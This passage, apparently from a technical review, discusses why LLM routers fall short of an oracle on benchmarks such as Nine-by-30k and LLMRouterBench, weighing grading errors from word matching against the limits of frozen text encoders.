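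Repeated sampling also can't correct grading errors that happen every time, such as rejecting a model's usual way of phrasing an answer. This could matter for Nine-by-30k, where about two thirds of the test queries are reading comprehension or open questions, which the benchmark grades largely by matching words. The gap to the oracle is 15.6 points on these queries, 10.5 on questions about knowledge, common sense and safety, and 6.5 on mathematics. These differences are consistent with grading errors widening the gap, but Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

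Another possibility is that the router's input lacks the necessary information. The text of a query and the model's weights and settings determine how likely the model is to answer correctly, but working out that probability from them might take almost as much computation as running the model. It is unclear how much of this information a small encoder can capture.

Switching between ordinary text encoders made little difference in either LLMRouterBench or *The Routing Plateau*, but these encoders may all lose the same details. Activations from a language model predicted success better, both in work by Wu and colleagues and in the earlier study *LLM Router*. Fine-tuning on more data also helped. At least part of the gap therefore comes from information that frozen embeddings miss and a better encoder can recover. Lu and colleagues suggest also showing the router the beginning of a model's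 answer, though the operator would then have to start running a model before choosing one.
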